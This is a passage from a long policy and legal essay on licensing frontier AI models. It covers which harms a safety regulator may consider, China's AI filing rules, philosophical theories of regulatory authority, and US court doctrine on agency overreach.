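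It is also unclear what counts as automation. Lorica asks whether a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training process would breach a ban on self-improving AI, and doubts that a ban means much without an enforceable definition. ControlAI would forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Amodei reports that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so that rule, if read literally, would outlaw the industry's normal practice. A narrower approach would be to measure how much a model speeds up its developer's research and, if the speed-up is large, to test the next model earlier and more strictly. The regulator would then refuse to license a model only if it found one of the direct dangers.

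Military use creates a different problem, because a threshold of severity alone would let a safety regulator decide which weapons the army may have. A model that helps an army choose targets could easily contribute to more than 50 deaths. Anthropic's list has the same problem, since it would count skill in offensive cyber operations against a model, and the armed forces want that skill. A licence can sensibly determine whether strangers should get it, but the laws that govern the armed forces should determine whether the state has it. Amodei treats autonomous weapons this way, proposing rules on command and accountability and a ban on their domestic use. Some proposals would instead stop developers from supplying the military at all, but Lorica doubts that bans on whole categories of customers would win much support.

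If severity meant any loss of money, a regulator could refuse a model because it would put people out of work, since 20,000 workers who each lose $50,000 a year lose $1 billion between them. SB 53 avoids this by counting only deaths, serious injuries and damage to property. There is also a principled reason to leave jobs out. The employer's saving and the worker's loss come from the same lawful use of the model, so an official who refused it would be deciding who should gain from a new technology. Legislatures normally make such decisions through taxes and benefits, and Amodei proposes remedies of this kind: wage insurance, incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support.

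Harm to children is harder to exclude. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm does serious harm through its behaviour, so preventing this is a safety function by the definition above. It is still a weak reason for licensing frontier models, because a small, cheap model below the threshold of 10^25 operations can do the same damage. The risk also depends heavily on the product built around the model, including its age checks and time limits, and a regulator can order changes to these after release. Separate laws can also cover these products, as in China, where rules for AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

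The concentration of power in one company may be as serious as any danger on Anthropic's list. Amodei compares it to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state, and doubts that either governments or companies can safely have sole charge of very capable AI. But this danger depends on who holds a model and how many others have the same capability, so no test of the model would reveal it. A safety regulator that refused a licence because the developer was too strong would be doing the work of a competition authority. It might also do that work badly, since a licence can protect the companies that already have one. Anthropic has an interest in keeping corporate power off the list, although Amodei raises the subject and supports outside checks on companies.

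### Political bias and the order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into its answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas it wants kept out, and Section 1 calls that ideology an "existential threat" to reliable AI.

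The order governs what the government buys. It states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, and a developer that ignores its principles may still sell to everyone else. A customer can reasonably want neutral answers from a tool its staff will use. If a licensing body required the same neutrality, though, a developer that did not comply could not release its model to anyone, and officials would be deciding which political judgements Americans may hear from it. The government may not limit itself to the role of buyer. According to Merits & Tree, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive practices in products sold to the public, issued a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI outputs in July 2026.

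Political bias can pass some of the tests for a safety function. Examiners can measure it with a set of questions, and a user may well regard a slanted answer as a malfunction. But it fails the severity test, because a slanted answer doesn't kill people or destroy property. An official could argue that slanted answers to millions of people may change an election and that a bad government may then do great harm, but the same reasoning would make newspapers a safety risk.

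### China's review of AI services

The Chinese government treats political content as a safety matter. Its basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It also covers discrimination, unfair competition and privacy. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities.

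By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, and another 955 applications that use a filed model had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Despite its name, the filing is close to a licence in practice. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau describes it as an entry procedure, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that the authorities have run a national campaign against unfiled models.

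A national standard that supports the filing process shows what the assessment involves. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 "safety risks" in training data and model outputs. The first is incitement to subvert state power, and others include gender discrimination, breach of trade secrets and defamation. The list includes the promotion of terrorism but names none of Anthropic's four categories. It is broad partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some risks in the 2024 document behind the standard are also familiar outside China, including bias, leaks of personal information and copyright.

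Under the suggested test, a provider assembles at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that concern socialist values or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Another 500 or more questions check that the model refuses when it should, and a further 500 check that it doesn't refuse too often. This last set includes questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so to pass, a model has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid it.

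A list can therefore be detailed and easy to test against, yet cover more than safety. The 31-item list is also open-ended. Four of its five groups end with a catch-all, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so officials can add new content without amending the standard.

The political purpose also affects which models the state examines. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption makes sense if the main worry is public opinion, but much less if it is cyberattack or loss of control, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

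Police inspections in 2026 suggest that companies neglect other kinds of safety. On 6 December the cybersecurity bureau announced that most operators had focused their resources on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 services had not implemented the national cybersecurity protection scheme. The bureau is responsible for cybersecurity, so it has reason to stress its neglect. It didn't blame the content rules, but companies tend to prepare for the tests they have to pass.

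Chinese officials have some concern about the dangers on Anthropic's list. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports an article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, lists six AI risks, with threats to political security first and cyberattack second. He cites Anthropic's Mythos as a sign of the cyberattack risk.

The rules may soon become more explicit. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft revision of the general rules for internet services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Article 3 would place the services and their supervision under the leadership of the Communist Party, and article 8 would require official approval to offer them. Article 59 would require training on data to conform to core socialist values, according to UDN's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*. The authorities had not adopted the draft when UDN reported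 on it in August.

### Can a safety mandate stay narrow?

China's safety mandate was broad from the start, with socialist values at the head of article 4. It shows how much a government can include under "safety" if it wants to. Sceptics of licensing could cite it as proof that a safety mandate for a general-purpose technology becomes a mandate over everything, but it provides little evidence about whether a narrow list would have grown.

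Defenders of a narrow mandate, such as Amodei, think that the law can specify catastrophic risks and that evaluators can test for them. Their critics partly agree on the first point. Ball thinks the risks are too broad for one licensing body, but still names cyberattacks, bioweapons and long-range autonomous systems as the most serious categories and would fund federal testing for national-security risks, so Ball evidently believes a useful list is possible. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a body with a veto would keep to its list under pressure from the AI industry and from groups opposed to AI. A testing body without a veto would face less pressure because less would depend on its decisions.

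The sceptics also argue that refusing a model for a narrow reason can have very broad effects, and careful drafting can't fully answer this. The skill that lets a model find software flaws for an attacker also lets it repair them for a defender, and the same model may translate documents and help with tax returns. An official who refuses to license it solely because of the risk of cyberattack withholds all of these uses. Conditions on release, such as blocking certain requests or giving defenders access first, can reduce the problem, but they don't remove it for an open-weight model, because users can strip out the safeguards.

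Other critics think a narrow mandate leaves out the harms that matter most today. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored present ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed later that year partly addressed this concern by including facial recognition.

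A narrow licence does not by itself prevent other laws from dealing with those harms. The danger is that Congress will offer the industry a trade in which companies accept a federal licence for catastrophic risks and the states lose the power to regulate anything else about AI. Under Anthropic's framework, which opposes such a trade, federal law would displace state law only on the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and complying with it would not give a developer immunity from state lawsuits. Without such a provision, a licence limited to four risks could leave children, workers and job applicants with less protection than they have now.

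## Theories of legitimate authority and the limits each sets

Theorists disagree about where a regulator's authority comes from. Some think it comes from an elected legislature giving the regulator a task. Others think it comes from knowing more than the companies it regulates, keeping promises that politicians would break, following fair procedures, or having the public's acceptance. Each view sets different limits on a licensing body, including on whether it may act on a harm that is not on its list.

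A hypothetical case helps show how the theories differ. Suppose Congress creates an agency that may refuse to license a model only if the model poses a grave danger of biological attack or cyberattack. A developer submits a model that is very good at bookkeeping and poses no grave danger of either kind. The agency refuses the licence anyway, because it expects the model to put 300,000 bookkeepers out of work. It states this reason openly, no one has been bribed, and the forecast may well be right. Does the developer have a duty to obey?

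The developer can't escape that duty just by showing that the refusal is bad policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists think a legitimate authority's directives are "content-independent" reasons, meaning that people should follow them because of who issued them. Without this feature, an authority would be only an adviser. For example, if the regulator's test wrongly flagged a safe model, its developer would still have a duty to hold the model back until a retest. So the developer of the bookkeeping model has to show that the refusal lies outside the agency's scope.

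### Authorisation: the agency acts for the legislature

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* of 1689 that nobody can have the power to make laws for a society without its consent. The people give that power to a legislature on trust, for their own preservation and the public good. Lesser officials get their power from the legislature's laws, so nobody owes them more obedience than those laws allow.

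Locke's theory limits an agency to the powers in its statute and to the purpose for which it has them. He illustrates the second limit with an army. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may have him put to death for deserting, but neither may take a penny of his money. Officers have their power in order to protect everyone else, which requires blind obedience in battle but not the soldier's money. Similarly, an agency may refuse to license a dangerous model, even if that wipes out a billion-dollar investment, but it may not demand even a small favour from the developer for some other purpose.

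Richard Stewart, an American legal scholar, described a modern version of this view in 1975. In this version, Congress makes the policy choices, an agency acts as a "transmission belt" that carries them to particular cases, and courts check that the agency has added nothing of its own. Stewart thought the model had broken down because Congress often passed vague statutes that left the policy choices to officials.

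If the transmission belt theory is right, the developer has no duty to obey. Congress told the agency to look for two dangers, and no elected official has decided to protect bookkeepers by keeping a model off the market.

Candeub (2020), in *Preference and Administrative Law*, observes that every grant of power to the executive involves discretion, and therefore some power to make law. Even a careful statute leaves officials to decide whether a particular danger is "grave". But the statute's wording still limits their discretion. Officials may disagree about a model that helps with half the steps of making a pathogen, but they cannot read "biological attack" to include unemployment.

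A more basic difficulty for consent theory is that hardly anyone has consented to the government they live under. One answer is that people consent tacitly by staying in the country. David Hume replied that someone carried onto a ship against their will doesn't consent to the captain's commands by staying aboard when the only alternative is to jump into the sea. This objection may undermine Congress's authority, and the agency's with it, because the agency's only claim to power is the statute. If the statute doesn't bind the developer, neither does the agency's refusal to grant a license.

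If Congress amended the statute to expressly allow the agency to refuse a model because of the jobs it would eliminate, Locke's verdict would change, provided that Congress made the rule itself. Locke thinks a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people authorised it to make laws and "not to make Legislators". If the amendment told the agency to refuse any model that would eliminate more than 100,000 jobs within two years, the agency would be applying Congress's rule. If it referred only to "unacceptable" job losses, the agency would decide what is acceptable and so make the rule. By the same reasoning, Congress could not let the agency add dangers to its own list.

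American lawyers have long disagreed about how strictly to hold Congress to this principle. Schoenbrod (1986) disputes two arguments that Stewart and Richard Pierce made against a stricter rule. One was that judges would end up making the law themselves, because they have no workable test of when Congress has delegated too much. The other was that a stricter rule would centralise even more decisions. The first argument is weaker for a licensing statute than for most, because Congress can list the dangers even if it must leave the technical thresholds to officials.

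An agency whose authority comes from a statute loses that authority when Congress repeals the statute or lets it expire. Locke thought that rulers also forfeit their power when they betray the trust placed in them.

### Service: the agency helps developers act rightly

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz started from the person who has to obey. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in Raz's work:

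1. Normal justification: the subject would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so.
2. Independence: on the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
3. Dependence: the directives come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects.

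To illustrate the normal justification condition, suppose a developer judges correctly whether its models are dangerous 80% of the time, and the agency does so 95% of the time. The developer should defer to the agency even when it feels sure the agency is wrong. If it obeyed only when it agreed, it would always be acting on its own judgement and would be right only 80% of the time. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own judgement instead of being one more reason for the subject to weigh.

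But the agency's authority extends only to questions it judges better than the developer does. Its staff are biologists and security researchers, who have no special skill at forecasting employment. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle how to weigh the bookkeepers' lost wages against the savings of small businesses that could use the model. On both questions the developer has no reason to think the agency's judgement is better than anyone else's, so under the service conception the refusal doesn't bind it.

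In a similar dispute about medicines, an economist writing on Econlib (2016) grants that the Food and Drug Administration may know a drug's risks, but argues that each patient is the expert on which risks are worth taking. A reader had replied that someone who knows almost nothing about millions of possible drugs has good reason to delegate much of the choice. Raz's independence condition allows for the economist's point where patients risk only their own health. It protects a developer much less, because a cyberattack would harm strangers who never chose the risk.

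Because the service conception compares the licensing agency with each developer separately, a developer whose own testers are right 97% of the time would have no duty to defer to an agency that is right 95% of the time. Hatheway noted that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the developers with the most dangerous models might be the ones with no duty to obey.

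A defender of licensing can reply that an agency contributes more than testing skill. A company that earns money from a release will tend to read a doubtful result in its own favour, and only a common rule stops a less careful rival from profiting when one company delays. So even a developer with excellent testers may act better by following the agency. This reply supports authority only over questions where developers are biased or need a common rule. It does not justify the agency's rule on bookkeepers, which developers don't need in order to test for pathogens.

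The reply may also fail for an unusually honest and skilful developer. The agency might still be right to enforce its decision, since running a separate regime for each company would be unworkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in enforcing a rule from having the power to impose a duty to obey it, and a government could have one without the other.

Raz added in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, although Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise. If the 2006 claim is right, a regulator can lose its authority by keeping its tests secret, even if the tests are good. A company that officials left out of the August briefings on the White House framework couldn't find out what the tests were, let alone whether the testers were better judges than its own staff.

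The amendment changes little here, because a vote in Congress doesn't improve the agency's forecasts. Congress could pay for a team of labour economists, which would help with the factual half of the question. A defender of the amendment could also argue that Congress passes Raz's test, since society needs one settled answer about who bears the burdens of automation and no company can supply it. In that case the developer would be obeying Congress, through the agency.

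Scott Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification condition fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Many people will think the condition misses the point of democracy, because a law can bind those who voted against it even if its makers were not especially wise. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* argues that expertise, consent and coordination give states authority over some people on some issues, which leaves "authority gaps", and that a law's democratic origin might close some of them. A follower of Raz can accept the gaps, since it is not obvious that every law in a democracy binds everyone. A theory that left no gaps would also be suspect, because it would be so convenient for governments.

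The agency can also lose this kind of authority without anyone doing wrong. If its best testers leave for better-paid jobs at the companies, it may lose its authority over cyber risks, and it can regain that authority by hiring good replacements.

### Expertise and credible commitment: the agency keeps a promise

Raz's argument explains why a developer might defer to experts, but not why the experts should be independent of politicians rather than just advise them. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote mainly about the European Union, gave an explanation in the 1990s. Politicians want to win the next election, so they find it hard to make believable promises about long-term policy. They can make a promise more believable by having a body that doesn't depend on votes carry out the policy.

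Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. A developer then spends $5 billion on a model that fails. Blocking it would reduce investment before the next election, while the attack that the testers fear might come years later or never, so the government is tempted to give way. Developers can foresee this, so they spend less on safety than they would if they believed the announcement. They are more likely to believe it if the decision belongs to an agency whose heads serve fixed terms and have no goal other than enforcing the test. Investors also need a promise that a safe model will get its licence even if the government dislikes the company.

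The promise is credible only if outsiders can see whether the agency has kept it, so the agency's mandate has to be narrow. Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with actual inflation. But an agency that had to protect both safety and employment could refuse a safe model because it put jobs at risk and license a dangerous one because it would create jobs, so almost no decision would count as a breach.

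Majone also argued for narrow mandates because he thought unelected bodies may pursue aims that benefit nearly everyone, such as preventing a power grid from failing, but only elected politicians should take from some people to give to others. The agency's refusal helps bookkeepers at the expense of the developer and its customers, so by Majone's reasoning that decision belongs to elected politicians, however worthy its aim.

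This is why the amendment doesn't fix the problem. Congress's permission makes the refusal lawful, but officials whom voters cannot remove still choose the winners and losers. The amendment also gives the agency a second goal, which makes the safety promise less credible. If Congress wants to protect bookkeepers, it should do so by law or give the task to a politician who answers for the result. An exact numerical rule would leave the agency less to decide, but forecasts of job losses are so uncertain that officials would still have a lot of discretion.

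Similar reasoning appears in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. The paper defends giving officials broad discretion over AI companies only where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. The aim of protecting livelihoods would probably fail the first condition, because a legislature can help workers through taxes and benefits instead.

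Majone's line between benefiting everyone and redistributing is not sharp. Any refusal hurts one developer and helps its rivals, and a year's delay to a model that speeds up medical research hurts patients. Majone's defenders can distinguish a decision's effects from its aim. An agency that refuses a model because of its cyber capabilities should refuse the same model from any company, whoever gains. That distinction is useful but becomes less convincing as the side effects grow, which is a good reason for the legislature to set the threshold of severity itself.

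Critics also object that knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to rule. A doctor may know that a patient ought to stop smoking, but can't order the patient to stop. Majone could answer that experts don't appoint themselves, since a statute creates the agency, limits it and subjects it to judicial review. That answer is sound, but it relies partly on Locke's theory, because it makes the agency's right to command depend on the legislature as well as on expertise.

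The agency also has to be as independent as its supporters claim. Schoenbrod (2021) describes an older approach to American administrative law that relied on disinterested experts "supposedly insulated from politics". An official who never faces voters may still hope for a job with a developer or reappointment by the president. Once outsiders can no longer expect the agency to keep its promise, Majone's reason for giving it power no longer applies, even if its experts are as good as before.

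### Procedure and public equality: the agency treats people fairly

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, approached the question through the form of law, and in *The Morality of Law* he listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. The Federalist Society's *Bureaucracy with Bumper Guards* discusses how two American scholars, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, have built a defence of modern agencies around this list. Fuller's requirements rule out some practices that a licensing regulator might find tempting.

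| Requirement | How a licensing agency could break it |
|---|---|
| General rules | Decide on each model without any rule |
| Publication | Keep the pass mark secret |
| No retroactive rules | Add a danger to the list after a developer has applied |
| Clarity | Forbid "harmful" models and leave the word undefined |
| Consistency | Order a developer both to keep and to delete the same records |
| Possibility | Demand proof that nobody could ever misuse a model |
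| Stability | Change the tests every few weeks |
| Officials follow the rules | Refuse a model that meets every published condition |

The bookkeeping refusal violates the last requirement. It is also unfair in the same way as a retroactive rule, because the developer couldn't have known about the jobs condition when it paid to train the model. If the amendment is clear and comes into force before the developer starts work, neither objection applies. Fuller's list limits how an agency may act, but it hardly limits what a legislature may tell the agency to prevent.

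Critics of Fuller, above all H. L. A. Hart, thought that a wicked government could meet the requirements on Fuller's list. China's national standard for generative AI is a fair test of this. Providers know the pass mark in advance, but a model can fail for inciting the subversion of state power. Fuller believed that rulers with bad aims prefer to act in secret and that having to publish their rules restrains them. Sometimes it does, but the Chinese government publishes its political rules.

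Theories of democracy can supply the missing limit on aims. Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* argues that the basic principle of social justice is public equality, which means that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) explains how authority follows from this principle. People disagree deeply about justice, so nobody can show others equal respect merely by imposing the policy they think is fairest. They can do so by giving everyone an equal say in making laws, along with basic liberties such as freedom of expression and a minimum of economic resources. A democratic assembly has authority because it puts this equality into practice.

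By this standard, the unamended refusal has no authority, because citizens disagree about whether to slow automation and the agency's officials have given their own opinion more weight than everyone else's. After the amendment, the developer has a duty to obey, even if the policy is foolish, because its owners and customers had the same say as the bookkeepers. *Public Equality, Public Reason and Liberal Community* (Zelić, 2015) explains that Christiano does not restrict the content of the reasons citizens offer each other, so voters may support the amendment out of concern for livelihoods or simply because they dislike chatbots.

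Christiano's limit applies when a law clearly attacks the equality that gives the assembly its authority. Suppose Congress also allowed the agency to refuse models that criticise the government. Christiano thinks that an assembly that knowingly violates the core of freedom of expression has no authority for that decision, so the developer would have no duty to obey it. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objects that a democratic decision should always keep some weight, to be balanced against the violation. Christiano replies that this weight would then sometimes outweigh an injustice as small as barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, which he finds plainly wrong. This matters for licensing because an agency that wants to censor will probably begin with one company and one model.

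*Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* raises a different objection, that a two-stage voting system could give people unequal votes and still meet Christiano's requirements. If so, public equality may not rule out giving experts a larger say over AI. Christiano could reply that citizens would disagree about who the experts are just as they disagree about policy. That reply is strong for a question like automation, where economists, unions and employers all claim to understand the stakes.

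On Christiano's account of the economic minimum, a society that left 300,000 bookkeepers destitute would weaken its democracy's authority. In the jobs case, this gives Congress its own reason to act, but income support would be enough, without any power over models.

### Acceptance: people believe the agency is legitimate

The sociologist Max Weber studied why people regard rulers as legitimate, not whether they are right to. He thought that people in a modern state mostly do so because they believe in the legality of its rules and in the right of officials appointed under those rules to give orders. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on Weber and on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept even unwelcome decisions if the authority hears them, treats them with respect and gives reasons they can understand. Abiri argues that good performance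 does not guarantee acceptance, so an agency could be right about every dangerous model and still seem arbitrary to the public.

Julia Black, who studies regulation, added that a regulator has several audiences with different standards, so a decision that wins over one may alienate another. In the jobs case, unions may welcome the refusal as the first sign that the agency cares about ordinary people. Developers will call it lawless, small businesses may resent losing a cheap product, and judges will ask whether the statute allows it. The refusal is therefore legitimate in the sociological sense for some people and not for others.

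Many judges and some developers would probably accept the amendment, since they already accept Congress's authority to make rules. Abiri recommends leaving decisions about AI to bodies that the public already recognises, explaining those decisions in familiar terms and giving people a real chance to challenge them. An agency that did all this might win wide acceptance when it refused licences in order to save jobs. It might also gain undeserved acceptance by frightening the public about AI or hiding its mistakes.

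Acceptance therefore can't show that a developer has a duty to obey, but it is relevant to that duty. An agency that everyone ignores can't coordinate developers, so it loses one of the advantages that gave it authority under the service conception. Acceptance also limits the agency's scope in practice, since an agency that uses up its goodwill on bookkeepers may have fewer allies when it refuses to license a model that could cause a blackout. A blameless agency could lose its legitimacy in this sense because of a false rumour, and a corrupt one could keep it through good publicity.

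### When the mandate and the competence come apart

The amendment changes some verdicts and leaves others as they were.

| Theory | Refusal to save jobs, not authorised | The same refusal, expressly authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (Locke) | No authority | Authority, if Congress made the rule itself |
| Service (Raz) | No authority | No authority, unless Congress or the agency judges the matter better than developers |
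| Credible commitment (Majone) | No authority | Lawful, but the wrong body to decide |
| Legality (Fuller) | No authority | No objection, if the rule is clear and came first |
| Public equality (Christiano) | No authority | Authority |
| Acceptance (Weber, Tyler, Black) | Depends on the audience | Probably wider acceptance |

The agreement in the middle column is striking because these theorists agree on little else. No theory justifies an agency in refusing to license a model for a reason outside its statute, at least when the agency also lacks special competence on the question. Cases are harder when an agency has either a mandate or competence but not both.

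An agency can have competence without a mandate if its statute, like Anthropic's list, leaves out chemical weapons. Suppose the statute covers only biological and cyber dangers, but the agency's chemists find that a model gives excellent instructions for making nerve gas. By Raz's standard the agency may well have authority, since its chemists know more than the developer and the developer has every reason not to help poisoners. Locke's principle and Fuller's requirements weigh against that authority, because the agency has gone beyond the law.

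Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalists, think certain ends are so urgent that a state may pursue them without its subjects' consent. Preventing a mass poisoning is surely one. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that even if everyone has a duty to support human rights, Amnesty International can't charge dues to people who never joined, since they may support the cause in other ways. Likewise, the developer's duty not to help poisoners doesn't show that it must obey this agency in particular. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the State of California might all employ good chemists and issue conflicting orders. Functionalists reply, correctly, that urgent ends often need one body to coordinate everyone, but someone still has to choose that body, and here the statute does so.

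So the chemists' knowledge gives the developer a strong moral reason to hold the model back, and gives the agency a reason to warn the public and go to Congress at once. It doesn't give the agency the right to command the developer. This is uncomfortable, because Congress may act too slowly to prevent a nerve gas attack. Locke allowed a ruler some "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's direction, and a brief emergency hold might fall within it. A permanent refusal would not, because Congress would have had time to decide.

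The amended jobs statute is the opposite case, in which an elected body has acted without special competence. The objection from competence is weaker here than it looks, because whether to slow automation to protect bookkeepers is partly a question of how society should share gains and losses, on which no one is an expert. Competence does matter for forecasting job losses. If the agency cannot predict them better than a coin toss, it is imposing losses on the developer without any assurance that the bookkeepers will gain. A developer should obey the statute, but could fairly demand that the agency publish its forecasts and compare them with actual job losses.

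Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, distinguishes bodies that exist to perform a task from political communities and thinks that different standards apply to them. Licensing needs a similar distinction. The legislature needs democratic legitimacy to choose the ends, while the agency needs a mandate from the legislature and enough competence to carry it out. A legislature can therefore widen an agency's scope by passing a law, but the law doesn't give the agency the competence to do the new task well.

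A vote also cannot settle a question of fact. If Congress declared by statute that a model was safe although it had failed every cyber test, the model would be no safer. The developer could lawfully release it but would still have a moral duty not to endanger strangers. A careful developer can respond to a mistaken permission by holding the model back, but a developer that has wrongly lost its licence has no lawful way to release a safe model.

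## Overreach: the legal tests for acting outside a power

A developer that has wrongly lost its licence can still go to court. Judges will ask whether the regulator had the power to make its decision, but rarely whether the decision was the best one. Overreach means using a power outside its scope, and it takes three forms. A regulator may act on the wrong subject, as when an agency created to prevent attacks tries to protect jobs. It may use the wrong means, such as demanding money in return for a safety permit. Or it may act for the wrong purpose, such as punishing a critic while citing a test score as the reason.

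A regulator can make a mistake without overreaching. If it refuses a safe model because a test wrongly flagged the model as dangerous, the refusal is an error, but the regulator was still judging the danger that Congress told it to judge. Refusing the bookkeeping model over forecast job losses was overreach, even if the forecast was correct, because Congress had not told the regulator to consider jobs.

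American courts are lenient about an agency's technical judgements and set one aside only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted their own evidence. They are much stricter about how far a statute extends. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A developer will therefore try to frame its complaint as overreach, and the regulator will call it a disagreement about test results.

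### Wrong subject: action beyond the statute

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). A rarely used section of the Clean Air Act let the agency limit emissions from existing power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had always chosen systems that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it chose one that would move electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. No existing coal plant could meet the new limits without cutting its output, investing in cleaner plants or buying allowances. The agency expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

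The court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not given the agency this power. The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of extraordinary economic and political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization". The majority was suspicious because the agency had found a new power in an old statute, was deciding matters outside its usual expertise, and had adopted a kind of programme that Congress had repeatedly rejected.

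An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old statute would face similar suspicion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no federal agency has the authority to do so. Both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and their paper advises legislators on writing restrictions that will survive in court, so they had good reason to find such an authority if one existed. They consider the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in a 2023 order on AI. The act helps the government obtain scarce supplies for national defence. Model weights, the trained parameters of a model, are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them, and a law for securing supplies is a poor basis for restricting them.

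The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" imports. The court ruled against him six to three. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. For instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate trade in securities but cannot tax it.

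Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes and quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergencies can offer a "ready pretext" for taking over Congress's powers. The other three thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough, so the case is better authority on taxes than on the major questions doctrine.

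Some emergency restrictions on AI could survive a court challenge. The 1977 statute expressly lets a president "prohibit" certain exports and mentions licences as a means of doing so. A president who used it to stop a foreign company from buying a model would have a stronger legal case than one who taxed the sale. But the statute covers only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, so it could hardly support a general requirement to get a licence before releasing a model at home.

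Critics of the major questions doctrine, including Justice Elena Kagan in her *West Virginia* dissent, think judges invented it to weaken agencies. Congress often uses broad words on purpose, because it cannot foresee every problem an agency will face. This objection has some force for AI, where the dangers change quickly, but Congress can satisfy the doctrine without predicting each danger. As Mark and Scher read the cases, a statute need not list each policy, but it must make clear that a measure such as blocking an open-weight release falls within the agency's power.

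### Wrong means: conditions on a permit

Regulators often grant permission with conditions. The Supreme Court developed its test for these conditions in disputes about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a small beachfront bungalow with a three-bedroom house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their part of the beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road and so discourage people from using the public beaches nearby.

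The court struck down the condition because letting people already on the beach walk across it does not help people on the road see it. The commission could have limited the height of the house, or even required a public viewing spot, because either would have served the purpose that allowed it to refuse the permit. The court called this connection between the condition and the purpose an "essential nexus". Without it, the commission would be like a state that bans shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre but exempts anyone who pays the treasury $100.

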